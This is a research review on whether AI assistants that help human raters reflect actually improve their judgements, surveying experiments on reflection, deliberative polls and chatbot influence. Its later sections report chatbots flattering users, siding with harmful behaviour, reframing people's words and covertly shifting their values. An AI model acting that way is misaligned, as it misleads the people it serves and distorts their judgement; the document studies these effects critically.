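Removing an 89 percent chance of a million from both options in the first problem produces the second. According to the independence principle, what two options share should not affect the choice between them, so a person who takes the certain million in the first problem should take the 11 percent chance of a million in the second. Leonard Savage, who defended the principle, reversed one of his own choices when he noticed the conflict and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

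Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested in 1974 whether other people would do the same. They gave people problems of this kind, showed them arguments for and against their choices, and let them choose again. Few people revised their choices, and the most common pattern still broke the principle. Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse found much the same with larger samples in 2024 and 2025. The people who still broke the principle had heard the case for it, so it is hard to call their choices slips.

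But they had never said they accepted the principle. The rater's case differs if she has already told the researchers that good advice must not leave a man unable to pay his rent. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) treats this as a separate approach, in which people first endorse a principle in the abstract and then see where their own choices violate it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, took that approach with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They explained six principles, using coloured circles to represent lotteries. Two of these were independence and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter requires that a person who picks option A from A, B and C also pick A when only A and B are available. For each principle, participants could have it determine a choice for them or choose for themselves. Their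 decisions could affect their pay, which gave them a reason to take the question seriously.

About 85 percent of participants chose to follow any given principle. They then made 33 lottery choices, and those who had accepted a principle broke it about as often as those who had not. Finally, the researchers showed each person every conflict between an accepted principle and a choice. The person could change the choice, drop the principle, do both, or leave the conflict alone.

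People changed their choices to fit the principle in 47 percent of the 468 conflicts, dropped the principle in 13 percent, and left 37 percent unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the choices people changed as mistakes by their own standards. People may have left some conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In another version of the experiment, in which choosing for oneself cost a dollar, people left 33 percent of their first conflicts unresolved and 65 percent of their last.

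People might also have changed their choices because an experimenter had pointed out a problem. To test this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the reverse of each rule. Under the reverse of the rule about irrelevant alternatives, for example, a person who picks A from A, B and C should pick B when only A and B remain. Only about 10 percent of participants accepted each reversed rule. When these people's choices conflicted with it, they changed their choices in 20 percent of cases and dropped the rule in 35 percent, roughly the opposite of what people did with the sensible rules.

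This control is the experiment's most useful idea for anyone testing an assistant. Suppose the assistant shows some raters that choosing A conflicts with "good advice checks whether people can pay the rent", and others that choosing B conflicts with "good advice never asks about money". If both groups change their choices to fit the principle they were shown equally often, the raters are probably deferring to the assistant.

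Something close to that happened in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, which recruited 500 people and tested only the independence principle. People changed their choices to fit the principle in 31 percent of conflicts, and to fit its reverse in 31 percent. Those who did worse on a short reasoning test were more likely to change their choices than to drop the principle, while those who did better were about equally likely to do either. So a revision that restores consistency does not necessarily come from careful thought.

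Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one principle at a time, with statistics that accounted for repeated answers from the same people. Only two of the six principles led people to correct their choices significantly more often than the reversed versions did. These were the irrelevance of other alternatives and transitivity, which requires that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Some of the other comparisons had very small samples, so the analysis cannot rule out effects there.

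Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about irrelevant alternatives on 451 people online. On average, those who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected 21 percent of their violations, compared with 7 percent for the reversed rule. In the original laboratory data, the figures were 71 and 17 percent, so the gap shrank from 54 percentage points to 14. Just over half of the online participants had also accepted the reversed rule, which suggests that many did not understand it. Developers often recruit raters online too, and should expect some to agree to almost any principle an assistant proposes.

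For independence, the reanalysis agrees with Slovic and Tversky that people did not reliably treat their violations as mistakes. They may reject the principle once they see what it requires, or they may not see the conflict, because independence is harder to apply than the other two principles. An assistant that explained the conflict better, without trying to persuade people, could help to tell these possibilities apart.

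A procedure that shows people the conflict without naming the principle gave more encouraging results. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They presented the same decisions in different ways. When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers broke the conflict into steps small enough to be obvious and let the student reconsider. The reconsidered choices were, on average, more consistent with almost all the principles tested.

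This is closer to what a non-directive assistant would do for the rater. It could point out that she wanted the chatbot to ask about savings when the man had children but not when he had none, and leave her to decide whether the difference matters. But showing people their inconsistencies would probably make them more consistent anyway. To find out whether the students preferred their new choices, an experimenter would have to show them both sets later without saying which was which.

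These experiments also don't show how many choices people would have changed if nobody had pointed out a conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck considered letting people revise choices that already fitted the principle, which would have supplied that baseline, but decided against it to avoid tiring participants.

### Judging again after the consequences

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* tried out its proposal for delayed judgements with eight people over two weeks. The participants installed a browser extension that detected conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on subjects such as homework, shopping and travel, and asked for ratings straight away. When a participant later opened an email on the same subject that shared enough words with the conversation, the extension showed the conversation again and asked for new ratings. For example, a booking confirmation could trigger the second round for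 someone who had asked a chatbot where to go on holiday.

The extension recorded 182 conversations and collected both sets of ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how the ratings changed.

| Quality rated | Went up | Went down | Average change on a 5-point scale | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
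| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

The second judgements were mostly less favourable, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant. The p-value for clarity was 0.068, and it would have been far lower if the test had counted all 29 changes as separate evidence. The test presumably compared people's averages, which is reasonable but means that the evidence comes from at most eight people. If the five tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is more than one in five even if nothing has changed.

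The interviews give a better idea of why people changed their minds. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it no longer existed. Another followed a chatbot's recipe, needed YouTube to understand it and was disappointed with the meal, although the extension had not recorded ratings for that conversation. A third spent more time with the relevant papers and raised the scores for accuracy and relevance. The first participant could not have found the factual error by thinking harder about the reply, with or without an assistant.

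The study had no control arm in which people rated a conversation again after 44 hours without an email to prompt them, so some of the decline could have happened without the email. The email was also only a proxy for a consequence, because it could share words with a conversation without showing that anyone had acted on the advice. The follow-up asked people whether they would rate the conversation any differently, which probably encouraged them to change their ratings. One participant said that the repeated surveys had made them more suspicious of the chatbot's praise, so the surveys themselves may have lowered the ratings.

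None of the studies of reflection assistants described so far asked participants to judge their own answers after a delay or blind. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* includes a delay but no reflection assistant. The simplest way to fill the gap would be to repeat the annotation study with a retest group and a group that reflects without the assistant, then invite everyone back after a month to choose between their two answers without knowing which came first.

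## How answers change after reflection, alone and with an AI

In one experiment on reflection without an assistant, people who had reflected were less happy with their choice weeks later than people who had not. The choice was much simpler than the ones raters make, but the result is a reason to doubt that extra thinking is always harmless.

### Giving reasons for a taste

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues asked students to evaluate five posters and then let them take one home. Two posters showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous. Half the students had to explain why they liked or disliked the posters, and the other half had to explain why they had chosen their degree subject. According to *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks,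 the second group rated the paintings at about 7 out of 9 and the humorous posters at about 4, and 95 percent of them took a painting home. The students who had given reasons about the posters were more likely to take a humorous one, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice than the other group.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who look for reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words and sound plausible, whether or not those features made them like the thing. The humor of a cat poster is easier to explain than the appeal of water lilies, so a student who finds plenty to say for the cat may conclude that she prefers it and end up with it on her wall.

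The rater could make a similar mistake. If an assistant asks for her reasons, she may switch to B because liking its question about savings is easier to justify than disliking its tone. She may later dislike a chatbot that writes like B.

The poster study's measure suits the rater's problem better than most, because the students judged their own choices after a delay. But a taste in posters may be little more than a first reaction, with nothing for reflection to correct. The students had no overlooked fact to discover about a cat poster, whereas the rater can discover that she overlooked the man's savings. The study is also a single experiment on students, and many psychological findings of that period shrank or vanished when other laboratories repeated them with larger samples. It is therefore better evidence that reflection can do harm than of how often it does.

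In an earlier experiment, Wilson and Schooler (1991, *Thinking too much*) judged 49 students' preferences among brands of strawberry jam against experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than students who did not. That disagreement was a mistake by a student's own standards only if she wanted to share the experts' taste.

### Explaining a policy and arguing alone

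People may also reflect badly because they think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain, step by step, how policies would produce their effects. Participants then rated their understanding lower and took less extreme positions. Listing reasons for a position did not have the same effect.

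In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments with about a thousand people and replicated only part of this result. Explaining a policy again lowered people's ratings of their understanding, but it did not make their positions more moderate. So if an assistant asked the rater to explain what would happen to the man in the months after he resigned, she might become less sure of A without moving towards B. That could still be useful, because her lower confidence would be more accurate.

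In 2011, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber gave a more general reason to distrust solitary reflection. According to their argumentative theory, human reasoning evolved largely so that people could justify themselves to others and judge other people's justifications. In a discussion, somebody objects to a weak argument. A person thinking alone tends to look for arguments for what she already believes, and with nobody to object, she may end up more confident in the same answer.

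The political theorist Robert Goodin has more faith in solitary thought, arguing that people can weigh competing considerations and imagine other perspectives in their own heads. He calls this "deliberation within". In a study of citizens' juries that he and Simon Niemeyer published in 2003, the jurors' attitudes changed more while they gathered information and reflected on it than during the formal discussions. This can be reconciled with Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory, because the jurors were learning new things and the theory is most worrying for people who have only their own arguments to work with.

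### Seven minutes with the AI Reflector

An assistant might raise objections that a person reflecting alone would miss. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT tested the AI Reflector, an assistant they had instructed to stay neutral. The 1,173 Americans who completed the trial each read a short briefing on one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. They rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7.

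The researchers had randomly assigned participants to three arms. For seven minutes, people in one arm talked to the AI Reflector, people in another wrote down their thoughts without help, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then rated the policy again, discussed it for ten minutes in a group of three from the same arm, and gave a final rating.

The people who wrote alone had three fixed questions, about their view and the main consideration behind it, what they knew and might be assuming, and how someone with a different view might reason. The AI Reflector covered the same ground in replies of two or three sentences. Under its instructions, it could not praise or criticise anyone's position or imply that a less extreme view was more reasonable. It also had to stop asking for reasons once a person had given a clear one. This should reduce the risk, seen in the poster study,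 that people keep producing plausible reasons because somebody wants them.

| | AI Reflector | Writing alone | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating after the seven minutes | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Changed side (for, neutral or against) | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change after the seven minutes | 0.42 points | 0.30 points | 0.24 points |
| Average change from first rating to last | 0.73 points | 0.76 points | 0.79 points |

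The averages ignore direction, so a move from 3 to 4 counts the same as a move from 4 to 3.

The video was unrelated to the policies, so the 17.4 percent of people who changed their rating after watching it give an estimate of how many would do so just from being asked again. By that estimate, more than half of the changes in the AI arm would have happened anyway. The AI Reflector led about 13 more people per 100 to change their rating than the video did, and about 7 more than writing alone. Writing alone led hardly anyone to switch sides.

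These rates are close to the 30 and 18 per 100 in the hypothetical trial described earlier. The estimate of improvement in that trial came from a blind choice a month later. The researchers in this study did not follow anyone up after the session, so nobody knows how many of the 13 extra people would have preferred their new rating to their old one.

By the end of the group discussion, people in all three arms had moved about equally far from their first ratings. The AI Reflector therefore seems to have affected when people changed their ratings more than how much they changed them overall. People in different arms may still have changed their minds about different things, or for different reasons.

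The averages also allow a rough check on whether the early changes held up. In the AI arm, ratings moved by 0.42 points before the discussion and 0.55 during it, but ended only 0.73 from where they started. Some people must have moved one way and then back. Movement that people later undo counts twice in the sum of the two stages and not at all in the total, so the discussion undid about

(0.42 + 0.55 − 0.73) / 2 = 0.12 points,

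or 29 percent of the early movement. In the video arm, where ratings moved by 0.70 points during the discussion, the same calculation gives 0.075 points, or 31 percent. The researchers adjusted these averages for differences between participants, so the percentages are only approximate. But there is no sign that changes made with the AI Reflector survived a conversation with other people any better than changes made after a video.

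### Writing alone in the same trial

People who wrote alone became slightly more extreme than those who watched the video, as the argumentative theory would predict. The difference was 0.13 points on a scale from 0 for neutral to 3 for strong agreement or disagreement. The evidence is weak because this was one of 18 exploratory comparisons at that stage, with a p-value of 0.041 and no correction for multiple tests. The difference in extremity between writing alone and the AI Reflector was not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish that the assistant prevents people from entrenching their views. After the group discussion, the gap between writing alone and the video almost disappeared.

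Writing alone also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood the policy, by 0.30 points out of 7 compared with the video, while the AI Reflector made almost no difference. The researchers later found that 42 percent of those who wrote alone had admitted not knowing something about the policy, compared with 22 percent of those who talked to the AI Reflector. In both groups, only the people who admitted this rated their understanding lower than the video group did.

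Everyone who wrote alone got a direct question about what they did not know, whereas the AI Reflector might or might not ask it, depending on the conversation. The fixed questions were probably better at making people notice their ignorance. A developer could combine the two approaches by requiring the assistant to ask the question in every conversation.

### Better discussions and better answers

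The researchers designed the trial to measure the quality of group discussions, not of individual answers. They used the Discourse Quality Index, a political science scoring scheme that credits messages for things such as justifying a position, acknowledging counterarguments and looking for common ground. Groups that had used the AI Reflector scored higher than both other arms, and 62 percent of them beat the median video group (50 percent would mean no difference). Groups whose members had written alone did no better than the video groups. The researchers detected a benefit from the AI Reflector only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

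The same language model, Gemma, ran the AI Reflector and scored the messages, so its scores may be biased towards the kind of argument it had encouraged. Another Google model gave the groups similar scores (a correlation of 0.88), but human raters are a more independent check. On the 89 messages that both the raters and Gemma judged relevant to the policy, the raters' scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70 overall, but at only 0.05 on respect for the groups a policy affects.

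Scoring a discussion, even perfectly, would not show that people's views had improved by their own standards. One participant opposed facial recognition as strongly as the scale allowed and gave the same rating at all three stages. After the AI Reflector raised the case for identifying suspects quickly, this person acknowledged in the group that the technology could help to find criminals and missing people, but still thought the risk to privacy too great. These messages scored high on the index, but a dataset of ratings would show no change.

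Another participant supported the work requirement on the principle that people who receive help should contribute. The AI Reflector asked how it would work in practice, and the participant said they had no idea. When the participant later said that health is a source of wealth, the assistant asked how that fitted with the principle. The participant noticed that people need health to work but would have to work to keep their health insurance. The rating stayed at 5 after the conversation and fell to 4 only after the group discussion. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, but the second shows how a conversation can reveal a conflict that the person hasn't resolved by the time they answer again.

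People in the AI arm also reported understanding the other side's reasons better than people in either of the other arms, by about a quarter of a point out of 7. For someone who wants to consider both sides, that would be a better way to reach an answer. But the researchers did not ask participants whether they wanted this or which of their ratings they stood by. They asked only the AI arm whether the conversation had helped them think more carefully. Most agreed, but people who had spent seven minutes writing might have said the same about writing just as often.

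### Questions or new considerations

The AI Reflector asked questions, but its instructions also allowed it to introduce a competing consideration, as it did with the one about identifying suspects. People who wrote alone had to think of the opposing case themselves. No group read the same considerations in a fixed text, so the trial cannot show whether people changed their ratings because of the conversation or because of the points the assistant raised.

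A study of persuasion suggests that the content of an AI's messages could account for much of the effect. Argyle (2025) tested four ways for an AI to argue against people's political views, and found that interacting with the AI was not much more persuasive than reading a single generic message. In what appears to be the same study, PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes a bot that asked reflective questions to help people talk themselves into a new view. The core facts and claims were the same in every version, and people moved roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the opposing argument. The result may not carry over to an assistant that isn't trying to persuade, but it does show that a bot can ask questions while pushing people towards an answer.

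New facts may also change people's answers. The AI Reflector could not search the web, so it suggested that people look up any information they asked for. Participants in its arm who looked something up changed their ratings by 0.76 points on average, more than people did in the group discussions. These participants were few and had chosen to search, perhaps because they were already unsure. But Goodin's jurors also changed most while they were learning about the issue. Some apparent changes in people's values during reflection may instead be corrections to their beliefs about the policy.

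### Deliberative polls as an outside standard

The AI Reflector trial counted changes in people's answers but did not measure whether the changes were good. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tried to supply a standard for judging such changes by comparing the influence of chatbots with that of deliberative polls. A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, aims to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly, whereas an ordinary poll records what people think now.

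The organisers first poll a random, representative sample of citizens. The participants then receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards, the organisers poll them again. At America in One Room, held in Texas in 2019, about 530 people spent four days on subjects such as health care and immigration. According to the educational website PolicyEd, neutral moderators ran the discussions and the briefing papers gave the pros and cons of each policy option.

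Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four such polls in the United States and recruited 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each person rated a set of related proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to the same models about travel. The researchers supplied an opening message, which participants could edit, asking the model to be a "discussion partner". They otherwise left the models in their default state and did not instruct them to be non-directive.

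About half of the proposals were about how chatbots should behave, so the study is unusually relevant to training. For example, people considered whether chatbots should be "predictable and inoffensive by default", and whether users who know they are talking to a chatbot should be free to have a romantic relationship with it.

People's ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points after a conversation about American politics and 1.30 points after one about chatbots. In both cases, about 44 percent said the conversation had changed their views. The rating changes include the ordinary variation that occurs when people answer the same question twice.

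Hewitt and colleagues then calculated the average shift on each proposal and compared it with the shift in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations too. The association was statistically significant for political questions (p = 0.02) and questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no such association among people who had talked about travel, so merely using a chatbot or answering twice does not explain it. The six models had very similar effects on people's views, even though participants rated GPT-5's conversations lower than the others on most measures. How much people like a conversation may therefore be a poor predictor of how it influences them.

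The polls brought people's views closer together, narrowing the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points. The chatbot conversations left that gap almost unchanged. Opinions as a whole became slightly more spread out after people talked to a chatbot, though the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more inclined than people with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this explanation.

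A deliberative poll is an outside standard for the rater, because it shows how other people's average opinion moved under conditions that many regard as fair. Suppose a poll's participants moved towards a wealth tax. One chatbot user might also move towards it because the chatbot flattered her, while another might move away because she noticed a conflict with something she had always believed. Comparison with the poll favours the first change, though the second is more likely to be an improvement by the user's own standards. The correlation with the poll also doesn't measure the size of the changes, so it would be perfect even if the chatbot moved people twice as far as the poll did on every proposal.

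Hewitt and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who disagree about a wealth tax may still agree that balanced briefings and discussions with opponents are a fair way to change someone's mind. A chatbot's influence is therefore more acceptable, other things being equal, if it resembles the poll's. This is close to approving a procedure in advance, except that the chatbot users never approved the polls. Hewitt and colleagues also warn against training models to match the polls, because a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than a poll does, and because the experts who write the briefing materials have to decide what to include.

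The changes in opinion that deliberative polls produce may not last. When researchers surveyed the participants in America in One Room a year later, most had gone back to their earlier policy views, according to PolicyEd. A presidential campaign and the COVID-19 pandemic had happened in between, so this does not show that participants regretted the views they held at the end of the four days. But if the standard should be what a rater thinks after a month or a year, their views at the end of a deliberative poll may be a poor substitute.

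### Socratic questions about guns, abortion and voting

*Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford, reports two experiments with about 5,000 participants in total. The first was about whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025) is a registered plan that appears to be for these experiments. In the plan, a Socratic assistant would ask people open-ended questions about their position without giving an opinion. People in other arms would write a paragraph alone, talk to an assistant that helped them manage their emotions, get help only with grammar, or wait two minutes, about the expected length of the Socratic dialogue.

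People with extreme positions became more moderate after the Socratic dialogue than after writing alone or using the other two assistants. The grammar assistant did not comment on anyone's argument, so the effect does not come just from typing to an AI. Writing alone was a relatively weak comparison, because the plan was for these people to write four or five sentences supporting their own view, and Mercier and Sperber expect this kind of solitary reasoning to entrench people. The fixed questions in the AI Reflector trial would have been a stronger comparison, since they also covered assumptions and opposing views.

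The second experiment covered abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification, and compared the Socratic assistant only with the grammar assistant. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. The assistant also had some effect on behavior, making people more willing to donate across party lines and less inclined to endorse extreme comments. But no group reflected alone, so the experiment cannot show that people needed an assistant for these changes.

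The effect was largest for abortion, the issue on which the two parties' supporters already agreed most. It was concentrated among people who started with low confidence, were easily swayed by cues from political elites and had little contact with the other party. These people may have had the least settled views and so the most to gain from thinking. They may also be the easiest to lead, which would produce the same result. Participants felt as much in control with the Socratic assistant as in the other conditions, but this does not rule out influence they didn't notice.

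Two further limits matter for training on reflected answers. A month later, the changes had persisted in some respects but not in others. The effects also barely spread to issues people had not discussed. If that also holds for chatbot replies, a session about the man's job would barely affect the rater's judgements on other subjects, so developers would have to pay for reflection on each kind of case.

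Analysis of the conversations linked the moderation to people considering other perspectives more, not to better arguments. The result was somewhat different in the AI Reflector trial, where people who had used the assistant justified their positions more fully in the group discussions than people who had written alone. Both findings can be true if a conversation can make someone better at explaining a view and more open to another one, without either effect causing the other. So if the rater gives more persuasive reasons for B, that is not good evidence that those reasons led her to B.

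### Size, direction and duration

The changes are modest once the control groups are taken into account. People who used the AI Reflector moved 0.18 points further than people who watched the video, or 3 percent of the scale's range. In DeliberationBench, answers changed by 9 and 13 percent of the range after the conversation, but these figures include any change that comes from answering the same questions twice. The comparable figure for the AI Reflector, before subtracting the control group's change, is 7 percent, and people who watched the video moved more than half that far.

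The AI Reflector's 3 percent is similar in size to the persuasion study's 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but it measures movement in any direction rather than towards one argument. It could be the same size if half the people moved up and half moved down. By the end of that trial, people in every arm had, on average, moved against facial recognition and Medicaid work requirements to a similar extent. A neutral prompt can still shift people's values in a particular direction, and an average that ignores direction would not show this.

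The trials disagree about whether reflection makes people more moderate.

| Trial | Length of the activity | Effect on extreme or divided views | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Reflector | 7 minutes | No clear effect | After a group discussion in the same session |
| DeliberationBench | About 10 minutes | No moderation | End of the session |
| Stanford Socratic dialogue | About 2 minutes, as planned | More moderate | One month, with mixed persistence |
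| America in One Room | Four days | Party supporters moved closer together | One year, with most policy views back where they were |

Length does not explain the pattern, since the shortest conversation moderated people's views and two longer ones did not. The choice of issues or the way each assistant handled disagreement might explain it. Hruschka and Appel (2026) found that people who talked to a bot that openly argued against them held less extreme views afterwards than people who had talked about something unrelated. When the bot also accepted other positions and asked questions, people felt warmer towards their opponents and recognised more limits to their own knowledge. Being argued with can therefore moderate people's views, as can examining their own reasons, so moderation in a trial does not show which of the two happened.

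Moderation is also not an improvement in itself. The Stanford plan treated a move from an extreme position towards the middle as a main outcome, which makes sense for researchers who want political compromise. But the participant who opposed facial recognition throughout might have seen such a move as a loss of nerve. For the rater, a middle position might be a reply that combines A's encouragement with B's question. She may well prefer that reply, but only she can say whether she does.

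How long a change lasts is also hard to interpret. If the rater goes back to A after a month, she may have recognized that an argument for B was poor, or she may have forgotten a good one. The poster study avoids some of this difficulty because the researchers also asked people how satisfied they were, and those who had reflected were less satisfied. None of the political trials reported comparable judgements from participants about their own changed answers.

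## How a neutral-seeming assistant can steer the person

A non-directive assistant doesn't recommend an answer, but each question it asks draws the rater's attention to one part of the man's situation and away from the rest, and each summary puts her reasons into words that may not be hers. If these influences happen to favour reply B, she can switch to it for reasons that come mostly from the assistant.

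### Five routes of influence

The assistant affects which considerations come up. It might ask whether the man has savings but not what the job is doing to his health. The question about savings favours B without recommending it. Ordinary chatbots also often add material of their own. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) analysed spoken conversations about feminism between people in the UK and GPT-4o. Even when the model had no position to defend, in 73 percent of conversations it brought in facts or examples that the person had not mentioned.

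An assistant can also raise both sides and then spend most of the conversation on one of them. If it asks four questions about rent and one about the man's misery at work, the rent will probably seem more important by the end. It can pass over the person's own reasons too. When Frantzi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to maintain that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the reasons given by 92 percent of the people who already agreed, but only 25 percent of those who disagreed.

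Restating what someone has said can change its meaning. If the rater complains that B "interrogates" the man, the assistant may summarise this as a concern about B's "practical questions", which makes the question about money sound reasonable before she has decided whether it is. GPT-4o altered the meaning or framing of something the person had said in 98 percent of the feminism conversations. Small changes like this can affect decisions. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32 percent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself, because the summaries made it sound more positive.

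Agreement usually steers people towards what they already think. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports on a study in *Science* which found that chatbots tended to side with people who asked for personal advice, even when those people described harmful or illegal behaviour. O'Brien's *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026) adds that such advice can damage relationships. If the rater says the man needs courage and the assistant calls this a perceptive point, she may keep A without examining it. But if she is wavering towards B when the assistant praises her, the praise can settle her on B.

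The assistant's wording can also end up in her answer. People tend to remember and judge a subject in line with what they have written about it, so explaining B in the assistant's phrases may strengthen her belief in B. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured the share of words in people's written advice that also appeared in an AI's messages. The share was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for messages from the person's own conversation than for messages from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same case. People rarely copied whole phrases, so the borrowing would be hard to spot by reading one answer.

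### Value priorities after a neutral conversation

Rahman and colleagues tested whether a conversation can change people's values when the assistant neither mentions values nor gives advice. They asked 200 American adults to read three requests for advice from Reddit, one at a time, and write what they would recommend. Each request involved a conflict between personal interests and obligations to other people. One writer had to choose between a better job in another city and staying in a city that they and their partner liked. Another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship, wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. The third, a 23-year-old, was about to move out, although his family relied on his rent and on his care for a younger sibling.

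Participants wrote their first and third pieces of advice without AI. Before the second, 150 talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. All three models had the same prompt, which described a thinking partner "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them". The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the request.

After each piece of advice, participants read 19 short descriptions of people and rated how much each person resembled them, from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues sorted the ratings into four groups of values: openness to change (such as independence), self-enhancement (achievement and power), conservation (security and tradition) and self-transcendence (care for others). They subtracted each participant's average rating, so that the scores showed what mattered more to that person and what mattered less,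 and then calculated

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2.

A positive score means that personal interests outweigh social ones. All four groups began slightly below zero. After the second piece of advice, personal focus had risen 0.43 points more among people who talked to ChatGPT than among those who read the fixed text. The difference was 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. Divided by the standard deviation of people's first scores, these differences are 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. Experiments that try to change people's values, by naming particular values or confronting people about them, usually have effects of similar size.

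Most of the shift was in self-enhancement. People rated achievement and power as more like them than before, but did not rate care for others much lower.

The shift had faded by the next task. After the third piece of advice, in a stage that took about six minutes, the groups that had talked to an AI no longer differed significantly from the group that had read the text. Roughly a third of the narrowing came from the reading group's scores, which kept rising, and the rest came from the AI groups' scores falling. But a reflection session ends with the rater's new answer, so developers would record that answer when the AI's influence was near its height.

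People's impressions of the assistant did not reliably predict how much they shifted. Participants rated it on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness, and gave all three models favourable scores. Together the seven ratings explained 7.5 percent of the variation in how far people shifted, which was not statistically significant. However, each shift was the difference between two scores based on different sets of 19 descriptions, so it contained a good deal of random error that no rating could predict. The study could therefore have missed a modest link between liking the assistant and following it.

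The study also does not show that the shift changed what anyone recommended, because Rahman and colleagues did not score whether people advised taking the job or staying. They checked whether the advice of people who had used the same model became more similar, and found no sign that it did. The rater's priorities could therefore shift in this way without changing her choice, unless she was already close to indifferent between A and B.

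### The assistant's leaning or the person's own concerns

Rahman and colleagues suspect that the shift came from the models' own leanings. Earlier audits had found that the outputs of commercial models reflect the values of Western, educated and wealthy populations, which put relatively high weight on personal achievement. All three models also moved people in almost the same direction. But the analysis compared the wording of the advice with the wording of the conversations, and did not measure whether the conversations focused more on personal interests than on obligations.

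The conversations may instead have made people think more about their own concerns. Every request came from someone with a personal ambition at stake. A participant who spends ten minutes discussing whether an 18-year-old should be free to pursue his sport may start thinking about her own ambitions, whichever model she is talking to. That would explain why three different models had much the same effect. People who read the fixed text had less chance to think about their own concerns, since they typed nothing before writing their advice and spent about four minutes less on that stage. The live models could also raise considerations that weren't in the request, which the fixed text did not do.

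If this reading is right, the shift is partly what reflection is meant to produce. The fading is some evidence against this reading, because the third request involved the same kind of conflict. If people had discovered that achievement mattered more to them than they had realised, they should have applied that to the third request, and on average they didn't. But a person can be reminded of a real concern and then stop thinking about it.

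Two more groups could help show what caused the shift. One would write about the case alone for ten minutes. If the shift came from people's own concerns, this group should also come to give personal interests more weight. The other would talk to an assistant that asks mostly about obligations to other people. If the shift came from the assistant's emphasis, this group should move the other way. Whatever the cause, answers that developers collect straight after the conversation give personal interests more weight, on average, than the same people gave them before it.

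### Conversations with and without an assigned position

Frantzi and colleagues measured a specific opinion instead of general values. They asked 616 people to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Three groups then talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes. In two groups, the model had instructions to maintain one of the positions, though not to persuade anyone of it. In the third, it had no assigned position. A control group recorded a short statement of their views instead. In the table, a negative change is a move towards "not far enough".

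| Model's assigned position | Change relative to the control group | Conversations with new facts or examples | Sycophantic conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.37 | 73% | 98% |
| Not far enough | −0.96 | 98% | 87% |
| Too far | +0.38 | 88% | 87% |

In a study by Frantzi and colleagues, people moved towards whichever position the model maintained, and towards "not far enough" when it had no position to maintain. The study calls the condition without a position non-directive, but the model had no instruction to withhold its opinion or ask only questions. The result shows how an ordinary chatbot influences people by default, and a reflection assistant with a stricter prompt might influence them less.

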